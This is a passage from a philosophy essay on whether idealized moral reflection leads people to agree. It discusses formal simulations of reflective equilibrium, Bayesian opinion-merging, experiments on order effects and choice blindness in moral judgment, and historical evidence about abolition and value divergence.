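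Disagreement might also be harmless for a reason unrelated to subjectivism. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, follows Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty, mercy and loyalty have no common measure, so there may be no correct way to weigh them. Two people could then weigh mercy against loyalty differently without either being wrong. This is plausible for many hard choices, but it does not obviously excuse the planter, who gives Hannah's liberty no weight.

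If everyone agreed after ideal reflection, a subjectivist would say that the shared conclusion was correct for each of them, and would see no further question about whether it was true. Smith would need more than agreement among humans, because his theory requires agreement among all possible rational beings, and humans are a small and closely related sample. A realist would need some reason to think that reflection leads towards the truth, since shared evolved values could also explain the agreement.

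Made-up numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a realist thinks there is a 50 percent chance that ideal reflection is reliable. If it is reliable, the chance that all human societies would end up agreeing is 90 percent. If it is unreliable, the chance is still 60 percent, because they share so many starting values. Agreement should then raise her confidence in reflection only to 60 percent, while disagreement should lower it to 20 percent. Now suppose humans instead compare their conclusions with those of reflective creatures descended from lions. The chance of agreement is still 90 percent if reflection is reliable, but only 5 percent if it is unreliable. Agreement should raise her confidence to about 95 percent. No such creatures are known, so humans can so far compare their conclusions only with one another's.

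## What formal models show about convergence

The realist in the last example had to guess how often ideal reflectors would agree, because nobody can assemble them and count. But some philosophers have written programs that carry out a simplified kind of reflective equilibrium, and they can run these from thousands of starting points and compare the endpoints. Critics worried that making judgments and principles fit together leaves people about as far apart, and as mistaken, as they were before. Philosophers can use the programs to measure how far apart people end up, but not to tell who is mistaken.

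### How the model keeps score

Most of this work uses a model from Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). In the model, a topic is a list of sentences and their negations. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They can leave some questions open and can conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, but they can't include both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* is a set of sentences, usually a small one, that she uses as principles. The *background arguments* determine which sentences follow from which. They stay fixed, and a theory has to be consistent with them.

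Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

A measures fit, S systematicity, and F faithfulness to the starting commitments. The alphas are weights that add up to 1. Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is a proportion:

- For fit, x is a total of penalty points divided by the number of questions on the list. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point. An implication of the theory that she hasn't accepted costs 0.3.
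- For systematicity, x is the number of principles beyond the first, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies (including the principles themselves).
- For faithfulness, x is the share of all the questions on which she has dropped or reversed a starting judgment. New judgments cost nothing.

Because of the squaring, one misfit costs little and several cost a lot.

The person then reflects by picking the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeating both steps until nothing changes. Ties are broken at random. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always stops. They call the result a full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and her commitments are exactly what her theory implies.

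### One judgment reversed

In Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023), a small example uses four sentences about trolley problems, the philosophers' puzzles about killing one person to save several:

1. A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
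3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a fat man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

Someone starts out accepting the judgments about the judge, the switch and the bridge but has no view on the general principle. The principle implies her judgments about the judge and the bridge but contradicts her judgment about the switch. With weights of 0.55 for fit, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she adopts the principle and reverses her judgment about the switch.

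Working out the scores by hand shows why. The table compares three places she could end up, under the example's weights and under another set that Freivogel also tried in his simulations.

| Endpoint | Fit | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Z with weights 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the principle, reverse the switch judgment | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.9938 | 0.9725 |
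| Keep all three judgments as separate principles | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9125 | 0.9750 |
| Keep the switch judgment, drop the other two | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9750 | 0.8900 |

Reversing one judgment out of four questions lowers her faithfulness score by 1/16 of a point. Keeping all three judgments lowers her systematicity score by 1/4 of a point, because she needs three principles to cover four sentences. So she reverses the judgment whenever the weight on systematicity is more than a quarter of the weight on faithfulness. In the second set of weights it is slightly less than a quarter, so she keeps her view of the switch.

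Nobody has a good argument for one set of weights over the other. Beisbart and colleagues say the right weights might be part of the method, vary with the topic, or be chosen by each person. They add that the old dispute over whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative was premature, since the answer depends on the weights. This seems right, and if so, the method can't settle how far a person should trust her starting values, because she has to decide that before she can use it.

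The calculation also doesn't depend on what the sentences mean. Suppose the planter starts with the judgments that he may sell Hannah's daughter, that he may hire Hannah out and keep her wages, and that he must not take a newborn from its mother. The last judgment expresses the twinge he feels when he separates a family. Suppose also that the general principle is that an owner may do as he likes with the people he owns. It implies the first two judgments and contradicts the third, so the structure is the same as in the trolley example. With the first set of weights, he adopts the principle, gives up the judgment about the newborn, and scores 0.9938.

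The model contains no moral truth against which to compare one person's improvement with another's. It tests whether people agree, and the score measures how orderly their views are. A programmer could add a correct answer to each question and check whether reflection brings people closer to it, but the result would depend heavily on the answers chosen. Because the model rewards simple theories, it would do well only if the truth were simple.

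A position with a moral blind spot can also get a perfect score. Suppose a planter's commitments are exactly what follows from one principle, that only his own kind has any claim to liberty. His theory fits everything he believes, it has a single principle, and he has given up none of his initial commitments. All three measures equal 1, so Z equals 1 whatever the weights are. No other position can score higher, and his commitments stay the same.

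### Twenty-six thousand starting points

Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of background arguments, each covering seven questions, and gave each set two random starting positions, for a total of 26,000 cases. The sentences had no content, so the results concern only the method.

In 13,621 of the cases, the process reached at least one full equilibrium. The results exclude the rest because a person who falls short of full equilibrium can still improve, and critics can't blame the method for that. This is a reasonable way to judge a theory of justification, but someone using reflection to make a decision would also care about the 48 percent of cases that didn't reach full equilibrium.

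Of the 13,621 cases, 10,440 had only one endpoint, so about three quarters of these reflectors would end up in the same place however the program broke its ties. The others had several. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, a person has five judgments, and two rival principles each imply three of them and contradict a fourth. She can't adopt both principles, and they do equally well, so the program picks one at random. Negating a single one of her judgments is enough to break the tie.

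The model also doesn't represent how sure a person is of each judgment, so the two brothers who disagreed about their father's land would have the same starting position. Beisbart and colleagues say they left out degrees of commitment to keep the model small, and that adding them would be easy.

Agreement between people was much less common. In 2,444 pairs, both people had exactly one endpoint, and they shared it in 648 of these pairs, about 27 percent. Freivogel thinks this is respectable for random starting positions and random arguments. It does seem well above chance, since two people choosing blindly among 20 or so equally likely endpoints would agree about 5 percent of the time. But nearly three quarters of the pairs still reached different endpoints, although both people, unlike the planter and an abolitionist, had accepted the same arguments throughout.

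People can also differ without contradicting each other, if one has a view where the other has none. Freivogel therefore counted two positions as compatible if one person could hold both at once. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 percent at the start to 31 percent at the end. Part of this rise came from people removing contradictions within their own positions. Many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves once the arguments were taken into account, and a position that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other.

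Reflection also made 17 percent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. This happened when the only theories that could cover both people's judgments were very unwieldy. Each person then chose a neater theory, and the two theories contradicted each other.

Freivogel reran the simulations with four other sets of weights. The table lists these weightings from the most weight on systematicity to the least. The last column comes from separate runs in which he tried every possible starting position.

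| Weights (fit, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs with the same endpoint | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end | Median number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% | 55 |

People agree most when they care most about having a simple theory, and least when they care a lot about staying close to their original views. Freivogel suggests that critics have underestimated this effect. There are fewer simple theories than complicated ones, so people who insist on simplicity have fewer theories to choose from. Much of the agreement therefore comes from a shared taste for simplicity. The planter and an abolitionist who both like simple theories are more likely to agree, but they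 could agree on a theory that is wrong.

### From 870 starting positions to 22 endpoints

Some critics suspect that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and started the process from every possible position. A person can say yes, no or nothing to each of the seven questions, which gives 2,186 starting positions, leaving out silence on all seven. With the first weights from the trolley example, a median of 870 starting positions reached a full equilibrium, and these led to a median of only 22 different endpoints.

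Reflection eliminates most positions, but in all 30 sets, every sentence was part of some endpoint, and so was its negation. If one of the seven questions were whether anyone may own Hannah, some people would answer yes after reflecting and others would answer no.

This result doesn't depend on which random arguments come up. A person who starts with any self-consistent sentence and everything it implies has a perfect score and never changes position, like the planter with his one principle. So under these rules, every self-consistent sentence is part of some full equilibrium that a person could hold.

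In the original model, a theory with a single principle gets the highest score for systematicity even if that principle implies nothing except itself. Freivogel and Cacean's *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) examines "trivial" results, in which someone ends up with one commitment and the same sentence as her whole theory. It also compares other measures of systematicity, because the original has shortcomings. A better measure would probably eliminate the trivial endpoints, but the planter's view is not trivial in this sense because it has many consequences, including most of his colony's laws.

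Freivogel also answers that people who find others in very different equilibria should reflect further, as Scanlon thinks. The model leaves this step out because nobody in it meets anyone else. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several views but not just any view. He also points out that a single starting position almost never leads to every possible answer, which happened in 8 of 30,879 runs. This is good evidence that a person can't justify just any view by reflecting, which would make the method useless. But the planter's neighbour has only one starting position, and it's little comfort to Hannah that the neighbour's reflection rules out most other views.

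A society may also not need full agreement. Rawls hoped that citizens with different moral outlooks would each accept the same political conception of justice for their own reasons. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (Lohse 2023) uses the model of Beisbart and colleagues to study when this could happen. In a slaveholding colony, though, citizens with different outlooks might already agree that slavery should be legal.

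Seven questions are very few. Freivogel mentions a detailed attempt to apply reflective equilibrium to a principle about precaution, which involved more than a hundred elements. A hundred questions would allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ positions, far too many for a computer to compare. He also expects more questions to bring more ties and more endpoints. Freivogel and Cacean tested the original model and three variants, but drew no general conclusion about how well any of them performs because the results depended so much on the weights and the number of questions.

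### Is reflection better than tidying up?

According to the garbage-in objection, people who reflect will only put their existing beliefs in order. Freivogel's research poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with two simpler procedures. In *streamlining*, a person finds the smallest set of principles that covers her starting commitments and accepts whatever they imply. In *simplistic adaptation*, she keeps her commitments if they are consistent and otherwise discards one at random. If the objection is right, reflection should do no better than these procedures.

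He ran 11,250 cases with two sets of weights. With one set, people in the model moved further from their starting positions than streamliners did, and were less likely to keep their contradictions than people who dropped a commitment at random. With the other set, the model did worse than these procedures on both counts. The sets that did well put a lot of weight on fit and systematicity. He concluded that reflective equilibrium need not be too conservative, a question he took up again in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?* (2024).

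This answers critics who think the method can't change anyone's mind very much. It does less to answer those who worry about errors, because moving far from the starting point is an improvement only if the person moves in the right direction. The planter who gives up his twinge, for example, moves further than the one who keeps it, but his values get worse.

People who cling to their starting judgments have a different problem. In his doctoral thesis, *Virtuously Circular* (2023), Freivogel varied the weights given to fit and faithfulness over ten random sets of arguments. On average, about 74 percent of the best-scoring endpoints were full equilibria when fit counted for more than faithfulness, compared with about 13 percent when it didn't. In the second case, people kept judgments that their theories could not explain. That falls short of full equilibrium in the model, but it may not be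 a mistake in real life. An abolitionist in 1800 who couldn't fit her horror of slavery into any theory she knew would have been right to keep it.

### Starting together and ending apart

The pairs in these simulations began with different judgments, but that may not fully explain their disagreements. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found that people can diverge even if they start from the same place.

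In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, a person sees every sentence at once. In this one, she starts with a rule and meets cases one at a time, as philosophers do when somebody thinks of a new counterexample. Each case is a string of yes and no answers about its features. For the question of whether Emma knows she has a diamond in her pocket, one feature might be whether a thief tried to steal it, and another whether the original stone was a fake. When her rule and her intuition clash, the person has four options:

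- ignore the intuition
- put the case aside for later
- change the rule
- change how closely a case has to match the rule

People who start with the same values can diverge if they make different choices as they reflect. Suppose twin sisters both believe that an owner may treat the people he owns as he pleases, and have the same feelings about every case. They hear about a man who whipped a boy to death, and both feel that it was wrong. One sister decides she is being squeamish and keeps the rule. The other changes it to forbid cruelty. Next they hear about a child sold away from his mother. The first sister has the same rule as before and some practice in overruling her feelings. The second has to ask whether the sale was cruel. They have considered the same cases in the same order, and the method doesn't specify which response to choose.

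Baumgaertner and Lassiter guaranteed that everyone in the simulation would reach an equilibrium of their own. They also tried giving people the same intuitions, the same starting rule, the same way of updating it, similar strategies for handling conflicts, and agreement on some necessary conditions. Each of these limited divergence, but people could still diverge even with much of this help. Baumgaertner and Lassiter deliberately made the model favorable to the method, so they expect real people working alone to do no better.

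They warn against ranking their model against the earlier one, since the two represent different ways of reflecting. Still, the number of possible endpoints may depend on how many cases a person can see at once. Someone who surveys all the cases together has few choices to make and usually has only one possible endpoint. Someone who meets cases as they come has to choose repeatedly, and each choice affects how she sees the next case. Real people are much more like the second person, although an ideal reflector might be more like the first.

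Real communities do often agree, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think this is probably because people influence each other. That is plausible, but the hundred planters who talked every evening also came to agree by influencing each other.

### What evidence adds

People in these simulations learn nothing new and only rearrange their beliefs in light of arguments they already had. Bayesian models describe how people should respond to evidence, and they allow a more precise definition of a blind spot. *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (Dellsén 2024) combines the two approaches, describing reflective equilibrium as a kind of harmony between how confident a person is in various claims and which claims she accepts.

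A Bayesian gives each claim a probability and updates it by a fixed rule. She multiplies her odds by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the claim is that the families on the planter's estate would farm well if they worked for themselves. The neighbour gives it a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The planter gives it 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99. They then see five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the claim is true. Both multiply their odds by 3 five times, for a total factor of 243. The neighbour's odds become 243 to 1, a probability of 0.996, and the planter's odds become 243 to 99, a probability of 0.71.

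The neighbour and the planter end up closer together, but the gap between them first grows from 0.49 to 0.82. That is the gap after two pieces of evidence, when the neighbour is at 0.90 and the planter at 0.08. Anyone who checked at that point might conclude that evidence was useless or even harmful, although both people had responded to it correctly. The planter would need two more pieces after the fifth to pass 0.95, and someone who started at one in a million would need 16 in all.

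A very low probability therefore only delays agreement, but a probability of zero prevents it, because zero stays zero however many times he multiplies it by 3. If the planter is absolutely certain that the families could not manage, he will watch them manage for twenty years and put it down to luck, good soil, or secret help.

The neighbour can have the same kind of blind spot about a witness. Suppose she thinks that an enslaved woman will say she could run a farm whether or not she could. Then Hannah's testimony gives her no more evidence than the juror got from the witnesses who were right half the time. If she starts at a probability of 0.5, she stays there however many conversations they have. She has an open mind about the claim and listens politely, but she decided beforehand that she could learn nothing about it from what Hannah says.

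The neighbour can overcome this blind spot if she is not quite certain that Hannah is unreliable. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Hannah is a good witness, who is right 90 percent of the time, and a 90 percent chance that Hannah is only guessing and is right half the time. Hannah then tells her ten things she can check, such as which field flooded and who mended the well, and all ten are true. Each one multiplies the odds that Hannah is a good witness by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), and together they raise the probability from 10 percent to about 98 percent. If the neighbour had started at zero, she would have put all ten down to luck. She also has to accept that someone who is reliable about wells is reliable about what her own life is like, and a person with a motive to deny that could do so.

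A person can also fail to consider a claim. Bayes's rule describes how to change the probabilities of hypotheses people already have, but as Baumgaertner and Lassiter note, it doesn't explain where hypotheses come from. If it has never occurred to the neighbour that it is wrong to own people, she has no probability for that claim that she could raise. Likewise, her moral parliament has no delegate for it.

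### The merging of opinions

People sometimes cite a theorem to show that evidence must bring reasonable people together in the end. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved it in 1962. It applies to two people who meet these conditions:

- Each has a probability for everything they might ever observe, including facts about endless sequences of observations, and these probabilities follow the standard laws.
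- They see the same observations and update on them by Bayes's rule.
- They agree about what is impossible, meaning that whenever one of them gives an event a probability of zero, so does the other.

Under these conditions, each of them is certain at the start that their predictions about all future observations will become arbitrarily close to each other. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

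The condition about impossibility is stricter than it looks. Suppose one man is certain that a coin lands heads 50 percent of the time in the long run, and another is certain that the rate is 60 percent. Both think any finite run of tosses is possible, so nothing they see will ever seem impossible to either. But the first man gives zero probability to a long-run rate of 60 percent, so they will go on giving heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 on each toss forever. If the rate is 60 percent, and the first man had given it even a one in a million chance, he would eventually have come to agree with the second.

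The theorem is also about predictions. The planter and an abolitionist could meet all its conditions and come to expect the same harvests, the same escapes, and the same grief when a child is sold. If the planter thinks that none of these things is more likely if slavery is wrong than if it is right, none of them will change his mind about it. The abolitionist may reply that the grief is what makes slavery wrong. But that is a moral premise, and the planter would have to accept it before the grief could count as evidence for him.

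## How human reflection behaves in practice

The reflectors in these models never get tired, and the wording of a question doesn't affect them. Experimenters have tested whether careful thinking protects real people from such influences. Professional philosophers are the natural group to test, because their job is to compare cases, look for principles that cover them and find inconsistencies.

### Which case comes first

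Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral puzzles to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair came from the trolley problems. In one case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar with a switch, and in the other, someone pushes a heavy man into its path. Some respondents read about the switch first and others the push. Among philosophers, 73 percent rated the two actions as equally good or bad when the push came first, but only 54 percent did when the switch came first. For non-academics, the figures were 68 and 53 percent. The order effect was no smaller among the 91 respondents with a philosophy doctorate and some expertise in ethics, at 75 and 50 percent.

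People seem to dislike the push whether they read about it first or second, but their view of the switch depends on the order. If they read about the push first, flipping the switch seems similarly wrong. If they read about the switch first, flipping it seems acceptable, and they then treat the push as a different kind of act.

At the end, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing him as a side effect of saving them. It is the usual justification for treating the push as worse than the switch. Of the philosophers who had seen the switch first, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen the push first. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) describes a further comparison, in which the order of two pairs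 of puzzles shifted endorsement in the same direction, with 70 percent endorsing the doctrine after one arrangement and 28 percent after the other.

The doctrine of double effect is famous among philosophers, so most of the participants probably already knew it. Schwitzgebel thinks that many of them let the order of the cases determine their verdicts and then chose a principle to fit. Someone could do this while faithfully following the method of reflective equilibrium.

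The philosopher Regina Rini found it puzzling that the order of the questions affected experts' answers. An expert who knows these puzzles should remember her own answers, and the order can't change what she remembers. Rini suggested that the people who wavered may never have claimed a settled view. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood added that someone may learn something from the first case, and that it is then not irrational to judge the next one differently. Schwitzgebel doubted that experts learned much in a few minutes from puzzles they had known for years.

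*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports a follow-up study that Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed partly to answer Rini. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. They told half of each group to think about arguments against their first reaction and about other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This half spent about twice as long on each case as the other half, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

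The extra thought did not reduce the order effect. Across all participants, 24 percent rated the push and the switch alike when the switch came first, and 45 percent did when the push came first. The average rating of the switch on a seven-point scale of badness differed by one point between the two orders, or about six tenths of a standard deviation. The order had just as much effect on philosophers who said they had expertise on these puzzles or had held a stable opinion about them beforehand. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases alike when the switch came first, and 56 percent did when the push came first. There were only 99 of these professors, though, and the gap between them and other philosophers could be chance.

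Wording had an even larger effect. Participants imagined a disaster that would kill hundreds of people and chose between a programme certain to save some of them and a gamble that might save everybody or nobody. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, compared with 32 percent when the same options were described by how many would be saved. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that this difference could be rational if people take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". But then the wording should have had the same effect on the second disaster participants considered, where the answers moved back towards an even split.

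The follow-up did not replicate the finding about principles. Endorsement of the doctrine of double effect was 59 percent among philosophers who saw the switch case first and 62 percent among the others. Only 66 philosophers were in the condition closest to the original experiment, so their data are consistent with an effect of more than 20 points in either direction.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) ran an independent, preregistered test of five well-known biases, using moral puzzles given to moral philosophers and laypeople. Taken together, the biases swayed both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Philosophers seemed to resist one bias, in a story about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. They gave similar answers whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman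 being killed. Wiegmann conceded that this advantage would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects at once, though he would bet on it reappearing.

### Defending an opinion you never gave

In the order experiments, people knew what they had answered. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people can be mistaken about that. In a park, 160 people rated twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail. The experimenter then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read out three answers and explain them.

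The clipboard was rigged so that a strip of paper carrying the original statements stuck to the back of the board, revealing a page with the opposite versions of two of the three. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state must not read people's e-mail now saw her own mark indicating strong agreement that it may.

More than half of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69 percent of people missed at least one. Many of those people then gave fluent reasons for the view they had just rejected. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original answers, and they agreed unanimously that 53 percent of the participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own opinion at least once. The unnoticed reversals moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and people missed almost a third of the reversals even on statements they had rated 1 or 9,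 the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong noticed reversals no more often than the rest.

Some participants may have noticed the switch and been too embarrassed to say so. Hall and colleagues tried to make correction easy, since participants could claim to have misread the form. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and counted even a late suspicion as a correction. Still, participants only had to explain their answers to a stranger in a park, which is very different from living by them. The researchers also revealed the trick a few minutes later, so the experiment can't show whether the new opinions would have lasted. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have found the same blindness in several other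 kinds of choice, and that people sometimes prefer the switched option seconds afterwards.

If a person can argue equally well for either side, her arguments are poor evidence of which view was hers, which makes it hard to find out her starting values by asking her to explain them. Hall and colleagues find it hopeful, though, that people have reasons against their own opinions and use them once they think the opposite view is theirs. The planter's neighbour may already know several good arguments against slavery. An honest procedure would have to get her to use them without misleading her about which view she holds.

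### When an argument works

Arguments can sometimes change people's moral judgments, although the experiments so far might suggest that people use reasons only to justify judgments they have reached in some other way. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave participants a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex. Most people condemn the couple and are hard to talk out of it. Participants read either a weak defence, that what the couple did adds to the amount of love in the world, or a strong one, that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it produces unhealthy children, so the disgust gives no reason to condemn this couple, who used contraception. Some participants answered at once and others had to wait two minutes. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only among those who had time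 to think.

The strong defence has the same structure as Street's argument about evolved values, so the experiment suggests that ordinary people can follow such an argument and be moved by it. The result deserves caution, since effects that depend on a particular combination of conditions often fail to replicate. In the same paper, Paxton and colleagues also reported that people who first solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers became more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater number. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a record of replication attempts, lists two failed attempts to replicate the paper. In at least one of them, the puzzles had no such effect.

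Even when reflection changes people's moral judgments, it does not always move them in the same direction. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports a newer study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. There is thus some evidence that reflection makes people more utilitarian and some that it makes them less so.

The best evidence that argument changes what people do comes from a university canteen. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read one article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with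 29 percent of the charity group.

The researchers also checked dining-card records of 5,981 purchases by 476 of the students. In an earlier report, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) counted those of at least $4.99. In the charity group, 52 percent of these purchases contained meat both before and after the class. In the meat group, the share fell from 52 to 45 percent. *Yep, It Replicates!* (Schwitzgebel, 2021) gives a fall from 28 to 25 percent for the same study, perhaps because its figures include cheaper purchases. The meat group's share fell by about a seventh in the first report and a ninth in the second.

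In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same three researchers taught 730 students in three more classes using a short argument by the philosopher James Rachels, and showed half of them footage from factory farms. Meat purchases fell again. An independent team led by Andrew Jalil had also found in 2020 that students bought less meat after a class about it.

This is encouraging, but it was an easy test. The researchers chose it partly because they expected Californian students to have varied and unstable opinions about meat. Rachels's argument also starts from something nearly all of them accept, that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. Students who change their minds are applying a belief they already hold, like a planter who believes that God made all souls equal and finally applies this to the people he owns. The class can't show how a student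 who sincerely thought that animal pain counts for nothing would have responded.

It is also unclear whether more reflection would bring proportionally more change. Schwitzgebel and others found that ethics professors vote, give to charity and behave at conferences much like people of similar social background. Under Hitler, ethics professors joined the Nazi party about as often as their peers. People often fail to act on what they believe, but years of professional reflection should have made ethicists less likely to join the party, and apparently it didn't.

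### Two centuries and forty years

A defender of idealized reflection can say that a few minutes of reflection, or even a career of it, is too short a test, and that history is a better one. In 2016, Michael Huemer argued that societies across the world have moved for centuries towards liberal values, by which he means equal respect for persons and opposition to needless violence and coercion. Governments abolished slavery and judicial torture, wars of conquest lost their glamour, and women got the vote. Because these societies began with very different traditions, Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and that people have slowly discovered this, with the more thoughtful leading the way.

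Abolition is an impressive example of moral change. Mauritania, usually listed as the last country to abolish slavery, did so in 1981, and no government now openly defends the practice. Simple self-interest doesn't explain the change well, since Britain spent 20 million pounds in the 1830s compensating slave owners for a reform that badly hurt its sugar trade.

Agreement is good evidence only where people reach it independently, and many countries abolished slavery under British pressure or by copying the laws of richer ones. Fifty abolitions might amount to only five or ten independent ones. Huemer's examples are also mostly areas in which people came to treat others better, and a historian who began with the number of animals in cages would see a different trend.

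In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed answers to the World Values Survey from 406,185 people in 76 countries. The survey has asked the same questions since 1981, including whether divorce or homosexuality can ever be justified. Jackson and Medvedev found that national values had moved further apart by 2022, especially on tolerance and self-expression. The gap grew mainly between rich Western countries and the rest, though countries in the same region became more alike.

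This is bad news for anyone who expected education, trade and the internet to bring everybody's values together by now. It is weaker evidence about where people will end up, because two countries can drift apart on the way to the same place. Suppose that acceptance of divorce spreads along the same S-shaped curve in two countries, and that one of them starts forty years later. These are invented numbers:

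| Year | Early country | Late country | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 12% | 0% | 12 |
| 2000 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 2020 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 2040 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 2060 | 100% | 88% | 12 |

Forty years of data can't show whether the two countries will end up agreeing. A survey that ran from 1980 to 2020 would find the gap between them growing sixfold, whether they later agreed almost completely or the late country stayed at 12 percent.

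The two kinds of evidence also conflict less than they appear to, since it is quite possible that views on slavery have been converging while views on divorce have been diverging. The survey has no question about whether one person may own another, because nearly everybody would say no and the researchers would learn little. Surveys of this kind concentrate on contested questions, whereas Huemer concentrates on questions that no longer divide people.

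Neither body of evidence shows much about ideal reflection. New generations can change a national average without anybody reflecting. Most of the survey's respondents have not heard the best arguments from the other side, and many have good reason to be careful about what they tell an interviewer. With unlimited time and safety, their views might move closer together or further apart.

### From ninety-eight seconds to a thousand years

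The laboratory results matter more for idealized reflection if accidental influences build up than if they wear off. If the order of two puzzles changes a philosopher's answers only for an afternoon, the damage is small, and an ideal reasoner could average it out by repeating the puzzles in shuffled orders. Much of the 2015 evidence fits a temporary effect, since the swayed philosophers showed no sign of changing their principles to match their answers.

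Accidental influences build up if a person uses today's verdict to judge tomorrow's case, as Catherine did when she judged the counting-house by what she had learned at the convent. The 2012 result, in which the order of the puzzles changed which principle philosophers endorsed, is a small example of this beginning to happen. Unfortunately, this is the finding that Schwitzgebel and Cushman couldn't repeat. Nobody has followed philosophers for ten years to see whether the cases they happened to meet first in graduate school still explain what they think. Such a study would be difficult, but probably more useful than another questionnaire about trolley problems.

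Idealization could remove some of these faults by definition. The ideal reasoner remembers her own answers, so she would notice if someone changed them, and "40 percent will die" means the same to her as "60 percent will be saved". But idealization can't, by definition, give her a settled view where the real person had none. If someone's opinion about pulling the switch in the trolley problem depends entirely on what she read a minute earlier, there may be no fact about her present values for the reflection to start from. Whoever designs the procedure then has to add something of their own, such as a tie-break or a preference for simple principles.

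All these experiments detect unstable judgments, because an experimenter can show that a judgment is unstable without knowing the moral truth. They miss blind spots, which are stable. The planter's neighbour would say that slavery is natural whether the question came first or last, and she would probably notice if someone reversed her answer on the form. The planter's twinge when he separates a family would look unreliable, because it comes and goes with his mood and with whether he is standing in the yard.

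## Whether hearing the excluded corrects moral blind spots

For most of the eighteenth century, the British public was largely untroubled by slavery. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied how this settled opinion changed, and she gives much of the credit to people who had been excluded from the earlier debate.

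Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how anyone could call this change moral learning without assuming that present-day opinion is right, a question she returned to in a 2016 chapter. Her answer is to judge how the change came about. A patient can trust a blinded drug trial more than a salesman's word without yet knowing whether the drug works. Similarly, Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, thinks that a society has reason to trust a change in its morals that came from reducing bias or from *experiments in living*, in which people try out a new arrangement and see how it goes.

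### A minister with no answer

William Henry Brisbane was a Baptist minister in South Carolina who owned slaves and edited a proslavery newspaper. In 1835 he read a textbook chapter by Francis Wayland, who argued that slavery violated the right to personal liberty. Anderson (2014) recounts in *The Quest for Free Labor* that the argument shook Brisbane and that he could not answer it without giving up his republican principles, but he went on justifying slavery.

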